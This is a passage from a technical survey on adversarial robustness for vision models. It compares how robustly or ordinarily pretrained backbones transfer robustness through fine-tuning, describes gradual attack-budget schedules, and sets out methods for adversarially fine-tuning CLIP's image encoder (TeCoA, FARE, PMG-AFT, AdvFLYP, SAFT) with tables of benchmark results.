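For tasks other than classification, most of the evidence concerns image corruption. Yamada and Otani froze ImageNet backbones and trained new detection layers on COCO. Under noise, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 36% of its detection score, and the best corruption-resistant one lost 16%. When they fine-tuned all the weights, a small Swin Transformer with no special robustness training lost the smallest share of its score in both detection and segmentation.

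Yamada and Otani fully fine-tuned four ResNet-50s trained adversarially on ImageNet at ℓ2 budgets from 0.1 to 5. The network with the smallest budget was the most resistant to corruption on ImageNet, but lost the largest share of its score on the new tasks. They conclude that adversarial pretraining doesn't help robustness transfer. That seems too strong, because the networks with larger budgets lost smaller shares, although they started from lower clean scores.

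None of these tests attacked the detector or the segmentation network. When Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked a segmentation model built on their robustly trained DINO encoder, it lost almost all of its performance.

### What each method keeps and costs

The table below reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the new task, at a perturbation budget of 8/255 unless another is listed. The first three rows use PGD-20 and the last three use AutoAttack. The backbones differ, so the rows don't form a strict ranking. Training compute is measured in forward and backward passes per image per epoch.

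| Method | What survives | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on clean images | Part of the robustness if the new images resemble the old: 42.2% with a CIFAR-100 backbone, but 16% at 1/255 with an ImageNet backbone | One forward pass, or one in total if the user stores the features |
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | Usually little: 3.9% with the same CIFAR-100 backbone | One pass |
| Full fine-tuning with an LwF penalty | About as much as with a frozen backbone: 17.6% against 17.7% | One pass, plus one forward pass in total to store the original features |
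| Adversarial full fine-tuning, PGD-10 | 48.5% with an ImageNet backbone | 11 passes |
| TWINS | 49.8% with the same ImageNet backbone | 11 passes, plus a search for settings on each task |
| AutoLoRa | More than TWINS, according to its developers | Slightly more than 11 passes, with no search |

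## Can a non-robust pretrained model be made robust by fine-tuning?

Adversarial fine-tuning can make an ordinary pretrained network robust, but usually less robust than a robustly pretrained one given the same fine-tuning. This matters because almost every popular public backbone was pretrained without adversarial training. Fine-tuning with full-strength attacks from the first step can also stop the network from learning the new task, though raising ε gradually largely prevents this.

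### What ordinary weights pass on

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness*, asked whether ordinary pretraining makes a network more fragile than training from scratch. They trained a ResNet-18 without adversarial examples on seven datasets, starting from either random weights or ordinary ImageNet weights. They made one of the datasets themselves from shifted and noisy images of the 26 letters. They tested with PGD-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. They give no unit, but this is almost certainly half a colour level, since 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 would destroy any image. The table gives accuracies in percent.

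| Dataset | Random weights: clean | Random weights: attacked | Linear probe: clean | Linear probe: attacked | Full fine-tuning: clean | Full fine-tuning: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6 | 40.2 | 86.5 | 3.4 | 89.8 | 15.7 |
| NICO (objects and animals) | 81.3 | 53.5 | 91.0 | 10.3 | 94.3 | 28.3 |
| Flowers | 61.3 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 8.2 | 92.0 | 27.9 |
| Cars | 74.5 | 53.6 | 41.9 | 0.1 | 81.3 | 18.6 |
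| Food | 74.5 | 28.2 | 58.6 | 0.7 | 78.9 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 57.3 | 78.5 | 0.0 | 95.5 | 1.3 |
| Letters | 100.0 | 99.9 | 59.6 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 2.9 |

With full fine-tuning, pretraining raised clean accuracy on six datasets and lowered accuracy under attack on all seven. Accuracy under attack fell most on CIFAR-10 and the letters dataset, where networks trained from random weights already had high clean accuracy, so pretraining added almost nothing to it.

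The gap on photographs is smaller than it appears in the table. When AutoAttack replaced PGD at the same budget, robust accuracy on Pets fell from 40.2% to 5.6% for the network trained from random weights and from 15.7% to 1.0% for the fine-tuned one. On Flowers, the fine-tuned network was more robust (11.4% against 3.5%). The network trained from random weights kept a lead of more than ten points only on CIFAR-10 (18.6% against 0.4%) and the letters (99.7% against 0%). Much of the apparent robustness of the networks trained from random weights therefore came from PGD failing to find attacks that existed. Neither kind of network would be much use at the standard budget of 4/255.

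The evidence on the cause is stronger. Zhang and colleagues computed universal perturbations, single patterns that push almost any image toward a chosen class. For the fine-tuned letters network, the pattern for "A" looked like noise, yet the network classified the pattern alone as "A" with 100% confidence. For the network trained from random weights, the pattern contained visible edges of the letter. The noise-like pattern also worked from the start of fine-tuning, before the network could have learned much from the letters. Patterns computed on the original ImageNet network fooled the fine-tuned networks but hardly affected those trained from random weights. The fine-tuned networks were evidently still using fragile features from ImageNet.

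Fine-tuned models inherited more of the pretrained model's vulnerability when the new images looked less like ImageNet, although this pattern is rough because it comes from only seven datasets. Larger networks passed on less vulnerability. After ordinary fine-tuning, average accuracy under PGD across the datasets was 16.7% for ResNet-18 and 29.6% for a Wide-ResNet-101 about 11 times its size.

Adversarial fine-tuning restored most of the missing robustness at this tiny perturbation budget. Average accuracy under PGD on the same seven datasets was 65.1% when only the fine-tuning was adversarial and 74.7% when the pretraining was too. But on Pets, adversarial fine-tuning from ordinary weights cut clean accuracy from 89.8% to 40.3%, compared with 71.5% from robust weights. Such large drops in clean accuracy were far more common in later experiments at larger budgets.

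### The same training from different weights

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, compared three sets of starting weights for a ViT-B: ordinary ImageNet weights, CLIP weights from about two billion image-caption pairs, and weights from PGD-3 adversarial training on ImageNet at 4/255. They adapted each in the same way, using PGD-7 adversarial training at 8/255.

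They also varied which weights they trained. Besides full fine-tuning, LoRA and a linear probe, they tried adapters (small layers inserted in every block), bias tuning (which updates only the constants the layers add) and prompt tuning (which adds ten learned tokens at every layer). All of these also train a new classifier. The table gives accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255, in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: CLIP | CIFAR-10: robust | Caltech-256: ordinary | Caltech-256: CLIP | Caltech-256: robust |
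|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50.5 | 45.3 | 51.6 | 25.9 | 5.3 | 36.7 |
| Adapter | 29.1 | 28.5 | 52.6 | 10.9 | 6.6 | 46.5 |
| LoRA | 47.7 | 41.0 | 56.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 45.2 |
| Bias tuning | 31.2 | 32.1 | 52.9 | 16.1 | 5.0 | 47.2 |
| Prompt tuning | 31.4 | 24.9 | 54.3 | 9.9 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | 0.2 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 48.2 |

With full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, starting from robust weights gave a gain of only about one point for the ViT-B and seven for a Swin-B. On Caltech-256, the gains were 11 and 14 points, respectively. The amount of data is a likely reason for the larger gains on Caltech-256, which had 57 training images per class in this experiment compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

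Methods that freeze the backbone depend far more on the starting weights than full fine-tuning does. Attacks change an ordinary backbone's features so easily that a linear probe on them can't be robust, and LoRA, which came close to full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, learned almost nothing on Caltech-256. With robust weights, the order reversed on Caltech-256, where the linear probe did best and full fine-tuning did worst, probably because the probe can't damage the robust features.

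Hua and colleagues used adversarial examples in both stages of linear probing followed by fine-tuning. With a robust Swin-B on five datasets, this raised average clean accuracy from 76.3% to 84.0% and accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 from 40.0% to 46.3%. Most of the robustness gain came from Stanford Dogs, where robust accuracy rose from 24.8% to 45.6%. The photographs in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet, so the robust backbone had already trained on these breeds, and the linear probe alone reached 45.5%. The method can't help an ordinary backbone, because its adversarial linear probe has no robustness for fine-tuning to start from.

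### A large study that favours ordinary weights

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (Heuillet, Bhagwatkar et al., 2025) reached a different conclusion. The study made 1,440 training runs, combining 40 pretrained backbones of 5 to 90 million parameters with two losses, three training schedules and six small datasets. Every run trained against APGD-10 at ℓ∞ 4/255. The researchers then tested the models on clean images, against AutoAttack in ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, and on common corruptions such as blur and snow.

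After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best combination was a ConvNeXt-B with ordinary ImageNet-21k weights and the TRADES loss. Its accuracy averaged 66% over all datasets and tests. The best combination with robust weights ranked ninth of 80. But with only five epochs, or with a linear probe, the top three combinations all used robust weights. Their best average accuracy was only about 41% after five epochs and 43% with the linear probe.

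Ordinary weights had some advantages in this comparison. It included 20 backbones with plain supervised pretraining and only five robust ones, so an ordinary backbone had more chances to rank first. The robust backbones were also pretrained only on standard ImageNet, while the top-ranked one was pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21k. The study still shows that robust pretraining isn't strictly necessary when the user can train for 50 epochs and search carefully for good settings.

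The loss may matter as well. TRADES adds two terms, the cross-entropy on clean images and a penalty for changing the prediction under attack:

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The clean term provides a training signal for the task even while the attack succeeds on every image. This could be why ordinary weights did well here, though the study doesn't test this. Heuillet and colleagues also report that robust backbones do best when fine-tuning uses a different loss from pretraining. All five robust backbones were pretrained with ordinary adversarial training, so the different loss was always TRADES, which did better overall anyway.

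### Why a full-strength attack can stall training

*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, tracks training that starts from non-robust pretrained weights and uses the ordinary adversarial loss. Standard fine-tuning on clean images starts learning the new classes in the first epoch. With attacks at 4/255, validation accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 of 50 on Caltech-256, epoch 25 on Cars, and past epoch 30 on Aircraft, whose classes are similar-looking aircraft variants. Longer delays went with lower final clean accuracy, with a correlation above 90%. Even at 1/255, clean accuracy could be up to 14% lower than with standard fine-tuning.

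The losses suggest that fine-tuning goes wrong because the network ignores the image. When a Swin-B trained on Cars at 4/255, its loss on clean images stayed almost equal to its loss on attacked images for the first 20 epochs, as one would expect from a network that gives nearly the same output for every image. An attack at 4/255 can move an ordinary backbone's features almost anywhere, so at first the attacked images give the new classifier very little information about the class. Ignoring the image is then the easiest way to limit the loss. Assigning equal probability to each of the 196 car models gives a loss of ln 196 ≈ 5.3 whatever the attacker does, while any confident guess can give a much higher one. Mądry and colleagues had also seen small networks fall back on a constant answer.

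### Raising ε gradually

To avoid the stall, Ngnawé and colleagues start with clean images and raise the budget in a straight line to its target ε_g:

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,\varepsilon_g & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

They chose T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37 for 50 epochs, based on how long a Swin-B took to learn Aircraft from clean images (11 epochs) and on the average delay under fixed-strength attacks (about 37 epochs). For a target of 4/255, the budget rises by 0.16 colour levels per epoch:

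| Epoch | Up to 12 | 17 | 22 | 27 | 32 | From 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0.8/255 | 1.6/255 | 2.4/255 | 3.2/255 | 4/255 |

By the time the attack is strong, the network has useful features for the task and has learned to resist a slightly weaker attack. The schedule also saves compute. Training used APGD-7, which takes eight passes per image, so 50 epochs at a fixed ε take 400 passes per image. If the software skips the attack while ε is zero, the schedule takes 12 × 1 + 38 × 8 = 316.

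They tested it on six ordinary backbones: ViT-B, Swin-B, ConvNeXt-B, ResNet-50 and two CLIP image encoders. The table shows averages over the six, in percent, with robust accuracy measured under APGD-10.

| Dataset and ε | Fixed ε: clean | Fixed ε: robust | Scheduled ε: clean | Scheduled ε: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, 4/255 | 65.4 | 43.0 | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| CUB-200 (birds), 4/255 | 47.2 | 23.6 | 77.4 | 34.6 |
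| Stanford Dogs, 4/255 | 46.0 | 18.8 | 70.8 | 21.5 |
| Cars, 4/255 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 82.4 | 45.3 |
| Aircraft, 4/255 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 69.2 | 29.8 |
| Caltech-256, 8/255 | 50.4 | 25.7 | 75.5 | 33.6 |
| Cars, 8/255 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 77.3 | 28.5 |
| Aircraft, 8/255 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 64.8 | 20.5 |

The schedule raised clean accuracy in all 60 combinations of backbone, dataset and budget, but it improved robust accuracy less consistently. At 4/255, a fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in nine of 30 cases, mostly where the model trained with it had learned the task reasonably well. On Dogs, for example, the schedule raised the ViT-B's clean accuracy from 56.4% to 70.7% but lowered its robust accuracy from 20.0% to 15.7%.

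Ngnawé and colleagues argue that the schedule is still better overall because it always improves what they call expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target. That average treats attacks of every strength as equally likely. But an attacker who can change each colour value by 4/255 has no reason to stop at 1/255, so accuracy at the full budget is a better measure of robustness to deliberate attacks.

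The baseline may also be weaker than necessary. The search for the learning rate and weight decay lasted 30 minutes per configuration and stopped unpromising trials early, which could reject settings under which learning starts late but succeeds. The schedule reused the settings from the fixed-budget runs, though, so it wasn't tuned separately either. AutoAttack lowered the scheduled Swin-B's accuracy by at most 1.2 points on Cars and Aircraft, so a weak test doesn't explain its gains.

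### What matters in the schedule

The experiments with other schedules help separate the possible causes. These are results for Swin-B on Cars at 4/255:

| ε starts rising at epoch | ε reaches 4/255 at epoch | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed from the start | 0 | 60.2 | 31.9 |
| 0 | 30 | 78.4 | 44.7 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1 | 48.6 |
| 12 | 12 (sudden jump) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
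| 12 | 37 | 84.7 | 43.2 |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8 | 35.8 |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3 | 24.8 |

After 12 epochs on clean images the network could already classify the car models, but it lost that ability when the attack budget jumped suddenly to its full size, and training never recovered. So starting without knowledge of the task can't be the only cause of the stall. Raising the budget gradually seems to matter more, probably because each new attack is only slightly stronger than the one the network has just learned to resist.

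Time at full strength also matters, as robust accuracy fell steadily when the end of the rise moved from epoch 25 to epoch 50. On Cars, starting the rise at epoch 5 and ending it at epoch 25 gave 5.4 points more robust accuracy than the standard schedule of 12 and 37, but 3.6 points less clean accuracy.

Drawing ε at random between zero and the target each epoch worked much less well. The Swin-B reached 30.1% clean accuracy on Aircraft at 4/255, against 73.8% with the schedule, presumably because the model sees strong attacks too early. An automatic version of the schedule waits until validation accuracy levels off, then raises ε until the end of training. This version reached 73.3% clean and 29.4% robust accuracy on Aircraft, close to the 73.8% and 32.0% of the hand-chosen schedule.

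### When robust pretraining is still needed

Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned robust ImageNet backbones on three of the datasets. The table compares the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-B when fine-tuned from ordinary weights and from robust weights.

| Dataset and ε | Ordinary weights, fixed ε (%) | Ordinary weights, scheduled ε (%) | Robust weights, fixed ε (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, 4/255 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 67.1 |
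| Cars, 4/255 | 43.2 | 57.7 | 68.4 |
| Aircraft, 4/255 | 4.5 | 38.0 | 62.0 |
| Caltech-256, 8/255 | 34.0 | 41.8 | 49.9 |
| Aircraft, 8/255 | 1.5 | 28.8 | 48.0 |

The schedule removes the gap in clean accuracy, but robust weights still lead by 6 to 24 points in robust accuracy, even though the ordinary ConvNeXt-B was pretrained on more images. On Aircraft at 4/255, for example, clean accuracy was 78.4% from ordinary weights and 78.3% from robust ones. The schedule is usually the wrong choice for robust weights if the aim is robustness. On Aircraft at 4/255 it cut their robust accuracy from 62.0% to 49.7%, presumably because the clean epochs erased some of their initial robustness.

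Non-robust weights sometimes do better than robust ones. On Cars at 4/255, CLIP's ConvNeXt-B with the schedule reached 74.1% robust accuracy, compared with 68.4% from robust ImageNet weights, and CLIP's ViT-B beat the robust ViT-B by 58.6% to 49.3%. CLIP may have started with better features for this task, because web captions often name a car's make and model. These results weaken Hua and colleagues' conclusion that a smaller robust backbone is a better choice than a large ordinary one such as CLIP. Their experiments used only a fixed budget for CLIP, and the schedule raised the CLIP ViT-B from 7.3% to 33.7% on Caltech-256 at 8/255.

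Whether robust weights are worth finding depends partly on the perturbation budget. At 0.5/255, adversarial fine-tuning from ordinary weights recovers most of the robustness. At 4/255 and 8/255, robust weights usually give a clear advantage, which is largest on tasks with very similar classes.

More downstream data should reduce the need for robust weights. Singh and colleagues gained from starting with clean weights on ImageNet, but they had 1.28 million images and the weights already solved the same task. None of the fine-tuning studies varied the number of training images on a fixed task, so it is unknown how much data makes robust weights unnecessary. Robust weights also help when training is short, as in the five-epoch runs, or when most weights stay frozen. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether a schedule would make LoRA work with a non-robust backbone, so the evidence still favours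 a robust backbone for LoRA and adapters.

Larger networks seem to need robust pretraining less. In the 50-epoch runs of Heuillet and colleagues, increasing network size from about 30 to 90 million parameters improved the average score by 12% for robust weights and by 43% for ordinary supervised weights. The medium-sized robust networks already scored well, so they had less room to improve. The study includes no robust backbones under 25 million parameters, where they might be most useful, and nothing as large as CLIP's ViT-L.

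## How is CLIP made robust by adversarial fine-tuning?

Adversarial fine-tuning can make CLIP's image encoder robust on tasks it never trained on, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. Much of the research since 2022 has been aimed at reducing this drop in accuracy.

Adversarial full fine-tuning, as described so far, uses training images from the user's own task. Zero-shot classification needs no such images, so whoever fine-tunes CLIP's encoder can't know which classes it will meet. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, write the goal as

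$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{T}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

where T is a classification task that some user may set later. The attacker knows T and the correct label, but the person training the encoder doesn't know T. In practice, researchers fine-tune on a substitute, usually ImageNet, and then measure accuracy on a dozen or more other datasets. The methods below freeze the text encoder and update only the image encoder. They differ mainly in where they pull the embedding of an attacked image.

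### TeCoA and FARE

In 2022, Mao, Geng and colleagues, in *Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced text-guided contrastive adversarial training, or TeCoA. It treats zero-shot CLIP as an ordinary classifier over the ImageNet classes:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,t_y)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,t_k)}}$$

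Here φ is the image encoder, z the attacked version of image x, t_k the text embedding of class k, and y the correct class. The formula leaves out the temperature. The attack moves the image embedding away from the text embedding of the correct class and toward those of the other classes, and training moves it back.

Schlarmann and colleagues dropped both the labels and the text. Their method, FARE, compares the attacked image's embedding with the embedding that the original encoder φ_org gives the clean image:

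$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

The attacker may leave the image unaltered, so a small loss also means that fine-tuning has hardly changed the embedding of the clean image. DeACL had used a similar idea for encoders pretrained without text.

### What each loss leaves free to drift

Suppose the fine-tuning set has two classes, dog and cat, and each embedding consists of three numbers. The text embeddings are (1, 0, 0) for "A photo of a dog." and (0, 1, 0) for "A photo of a cat." A third text, "A photo taken in snow.", has the embedding (0, 0, 1) and doesn't occur in fine-tuning.

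The original encoder maps a clean photo of a dog in the snow to (6, 3, 2). This vector has length 7, so its cosine similarity is 6/7 = 0.86 with dog, 0.43 with cat and 0.29 with snow. An attack moves the embedding to (3, 6, 2), and the prediction becomes cat. The table shows this embedding and five others that a fine-tuned encoder might give the attacked image instead, with both losses for each.

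| Embedding of the attacked image | Similarity to dog | To cat | To snow | TeCoA loss | FARE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 6, 2), original encoder | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 18 |
| (6, 3, 2), same as the clean image | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (6, 3, −2) | 0.86 | 0.43 | −0.29 | 0.50 | 16 |
| (12, 6, 4) | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 49 |
| (8, 1, 3) | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 9 |
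| (4, 5, 3) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 9 |

Both losses fall when the embedding returns from (3, 6, 2) to (6, 3, 2), so both methods correct the mistake. But TeCoA's loss is the same for (6, 3, 2), (6, 3, −2) and (12, 6, 4), so training with it wouldn't stop the encoder from reversing the similarity to "snow", which a later user may want to ask about, or from doubling the embedding's length. FARE's loss is high for both of these changes. The length doesn't affect zero-shot classification, which uses only cosine similarity, but it does affect multimodal language models, which use the embedding without normalizing it.

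The embeddings in the last two rows both lie at distance 3 from the target, so the FARE loss is 9 for each, even though one is clearly classified as a dog and the other as a cat. FARE doesn't use the class boundaries, so it can't give more weight to changes that cross them. It also preserves the original encoder's mistakes. If CLIP had mapped the clean dog to (3, 6, 2), FARE would have trained the encoder to keep classifying it as a cat under attack.

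Fine-tuning on ImageNet uses 1,000 class texts, which constrain far more directions in the embedding than two texts would. But TeCoA's loss changes little once the correct class scores well above the others, and the rest of the embedding can still drift.

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that staying close to the original embedding protects every possible text t:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),t)-\cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),t)\big|\le\min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}\right)\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2$$

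The inequality holds for any two embeddings. For (8, 1, 3) and (6, 3, 2), it allows the similarity to change by up to 0.70, while the largest actual change among the three texts is 0.31. The bound is loose, but it explains how FARE can preserve zero-shot classification without using the classes in training.

### The price on clean images

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet with each method. The superscript in the table gives the training budget, so FARE⁴ was trained at ℓ∞ 4/255. They measured robust accuracy with the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack, at 100 iterations each. The averages cover 13 datasets that weren't used in fine-tuning. All figures are percentages.

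| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | 13 datasets, clean | Cars, clean | EuroSAT (satellite images), clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 datasets, 2/255 | 13 datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 77.9 | 62.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA² | 80.2 | 60.0 | 50.1 | 26.1 | 37.3 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE² | 74.2 | 67.0 | 70.5 | 25.4 | 16.6 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 75.2 | 54.2 | 37.9 | 22.5 | 44.3 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
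| FARE⁴ | 70.4 | 61.1 | 63.8 | 18.3 | 33.3 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE² lost 0.7 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet and 6.1 on the other datasets, while FARE⁴ lost 4.5 and 12.0 points, respectively. At either perturbation budget, TeCoA lost about seven points more than FARE on the other datasets.

The losses vary widely. FARE⁴ kept most of CLIP's accuracy on Cars, while TeCoA⁴ lost more than half of it. On EuroSAT, which has ten classes, every robust encoder lost more than half of CLIP's accuracy, and FARE⁴ was not far above chance. FARE preserves CLIP's embeddings only for the images it trains on, and ImageNet photographs look little like EuroSAT's satellite images, which may explain its low accuracy there.

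FARE⁴'s lead in robust accuracy at 4/255 depends on one dataset, PCAM, which contains medical images in two classes. Even the original CLIP reached only 52.0% on its clean images. FARE⁴ scored 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack, as one would expect if it gave nearly every image the same label. Without PCAM, FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴ both average 31% at 4/255, but FARE⁴ still leads by almost four points at 2/255.

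TeCoA⁴ was also 11 points more robust than FARE⁴ on ImageNet, where its training loss had used the class boundaries directly. FARE² lost more than half of its average robustness when the attack radius grew from 2/255 to 4/255. The smaller training budget therefore preserves clean accuracy but protects less against stronger attacks.

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) defends CLIP at test time by adding a counter-perturbation to each incoming image. Because this leaves the weights unchanged, it doesn't require choosing a training budget.

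### Overfitting to the fine-tuning set

TeCoA² was more accurate than the original CLIP on clean ImageNet images and much less accurate everywhere else. One explanation is that the encoder adapted to the images and class texts of ImageNet and lost more general features in doing so. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a remedy called PMG-AFT, which uses the original CLIP as a guide. It adds two penalties to TeCoA's loss:

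$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,p_{\text{org}}(z)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

The class probabilities p come from the encoder being trained, and p_org from the original CLIP. The α term keeps the new encoder's predictions on the attacked image close to the original's on the same image, and the β term keeps them close to the new encoder's own predictions on the clean image. The original CLIP isn't robust, so its predictions on an attacked image may be wrong, but later comparisons show that guidance from them can still help.

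*Sim-CLIP* (2024) is closer to FARE. It trains the encoder without labels to produce similar outputs for a clean image and its attacked version. It reports an average of 3.4% higher robust accuracy in zero-shot classification than earlier robust CLIP models.

It is unclear how well PMG-AFT prevents overfitting. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) used PMG-AFT to fine-tune CLIP's ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at 1/255, then tested it on ImageNet and four datasets that share its classes. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images rose from 59.8% for the original CLIP to 61.7%. But clean accuracy fell from 29.7% to 12.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong, and from 33.3% to 21.5% on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions. Under PGD-10 at 1/255, the fine-tuned encoder's accuracy was 39.4% on ImageNet but only 3.0%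 on ImageNet-A and 9.6% on ObjectNet.

Xing and colleagues take this as evidence that the robustness transfers poorly to other kinds of images, but the results on the other two datasets fit that conclusion less well. On both ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) and ImageNet-S (sketches), the encoder kept about 68% of its clean accuracy under attack, slightly more than the 64% it kept on ImageNet. The drop seems to be specific to difficult photographs.

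### Fine-tuning on captions, as in pretraining

Xing and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning task itself causes much of the damage. CLIP learned to match each image with its own caption, but TeCoA trains it to match every picture of a dog with the same sentence, "a photo of a dog". That objective doesn't reward the encoder for preserving the differences between dog pictures.

AdvFLYP keeps CLIP's original task. It uses one million image-caption pairs from LAION-400M, with the contrastive loss both generating the attacks and training the encoder. AdvXL had trained on attacked images and captions in a similar way, but from random weights. Because one image's perturbation affects the loss of the others, the attack optimizes the whole batch together. AdvFLYP's batches had only 256 pairs, so each image was compared with far fewer wrong captions than in CLIP's pretraining.

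A fuller version adds two kinds of penalty. One is the same as PMG-AFT's, with captions in place of classes. The other penalizes the distance from the new encoder's embedding of the attacked image to both the original encoder's embedding of that image and the new encoder's embedding of the clean image.

The table compares these methods on a ViT-B/32 trained with PGD-2 at 1/255, with results averaged over 14 datasets. The older methods used ImageNet for training. TGA-ZSR, from *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024), builds on TeCoA. It uses the class text to compute an attention map of the relevant image regions and keeps that map close to the original CLIP's.

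| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10 at 1/255 (%) | AutoAttack at 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| FARE | 59.5 | 21.9 | 21.0 |
| TeCoA | 51.4 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3 | 35.9 | 33.9 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3 | 37.9 | 0.1 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3 | 36.0 | 34.9 |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.8 | 39.2 | 37.7 |

The full AdvFLYP had 3.8 points higher robust accuracy than PMG-AFT against AutoAttack, and 1.6 points higher clean accuracy. The penalty on predictions raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered clean accuracy slightly, while the penalty on embeddings raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and left robust accuracy almost unchanged.

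To separate the effect of the loss from that of the data, Xing and colleagues used another model to caption the ImageNet images, then fine-tuned CLIP on the image-caption pairs with the contrastive loss. This beat the earlier methods but not AdvFLYP, so both the captions and the more varied web images seem to help. Adding more web data improved the results further.

On EuroSAT, AdvFLYP with both penalties was less robust than TeCoA, with 11.5% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 13.1%. AdvFLYP's clean accuracy on ImageNet-A was 13.3%, only one point above PMG-AFT's. So training on web images didn't prevent the loss of accuracy on difficult photographs, which suggests that overfitting to ImageNet isn't the main cause of that loss. Training at 1/255 also doesn't protect against much stronger attacks. At 4/255, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 4.0% for AdvFLYP with both penalties and 2.5%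 for TeCoA.

FARE looks much weaker in this comparison than it did on the ViT-L/14, but network size is probably not the reason. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) retrained a ViT-B/32 with PGD-10 at 4/255 and found FARE and TeCoA about equally robust on 13 unseen datasets (23.5% and 23.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255). The larger budget or the stronger training attack seems to suit FARE better.

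A large gain over FARE at 1/255 is weak evidence for a new method, since plain TeCoA beat FARE by 12 points under PGD-10 in Xing and colleagues' comparison. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), for example, reports an average gain of 6.4% over FARE under PGD-20 at 1/255.

The ranking of the other methods also depends on the setup. *AGFT* (2026) notes that PMG-AFT's developers used a smaller dataset, so their default settings may not suit ImageNet. In Xing and colleagues' ImageNet runs, PMG-AFT had higher clean accuracy than TeCoA. But when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, a low-resolution version with 200 classes, PMG-AFT averaged 37.4% on 15 unseen datasets, compared with 43.1% for TeCoA.

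### Richer class texts

The SAFT method of Zhang and colleagues keeps the labelled images but replaces the short class texts. They first attacked CLIP on six animal classes using the sentence "A photo of a …", and the attack always lowered the image's similarity to that sentence. When they measured similarity to detailed descriptions written by a language model, 64.8% of the attacked images scored lower than the clean ones. With a measure that also compares separate crops of the image, only 28.6% did. They conclude that an attack on one fixed sentence partly exploits its wording, so the attacked images are weak training examples.

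SAFT trains in four steps:

1. A language model writes several descriptions of each class, such as "a furry mammal with four legs that barks" for a dog.
2. CLIP's text encoder scores each description by its similarity to the class name, and SAFT keeps the five with the highest scores. This removes descriptions that the language model got wrong.
3. The attack changes the image to lower its average similarity to the five descriptions:

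$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\,t_y^{(m)}\big)$$

4. Training raises the same average on the attacked image.

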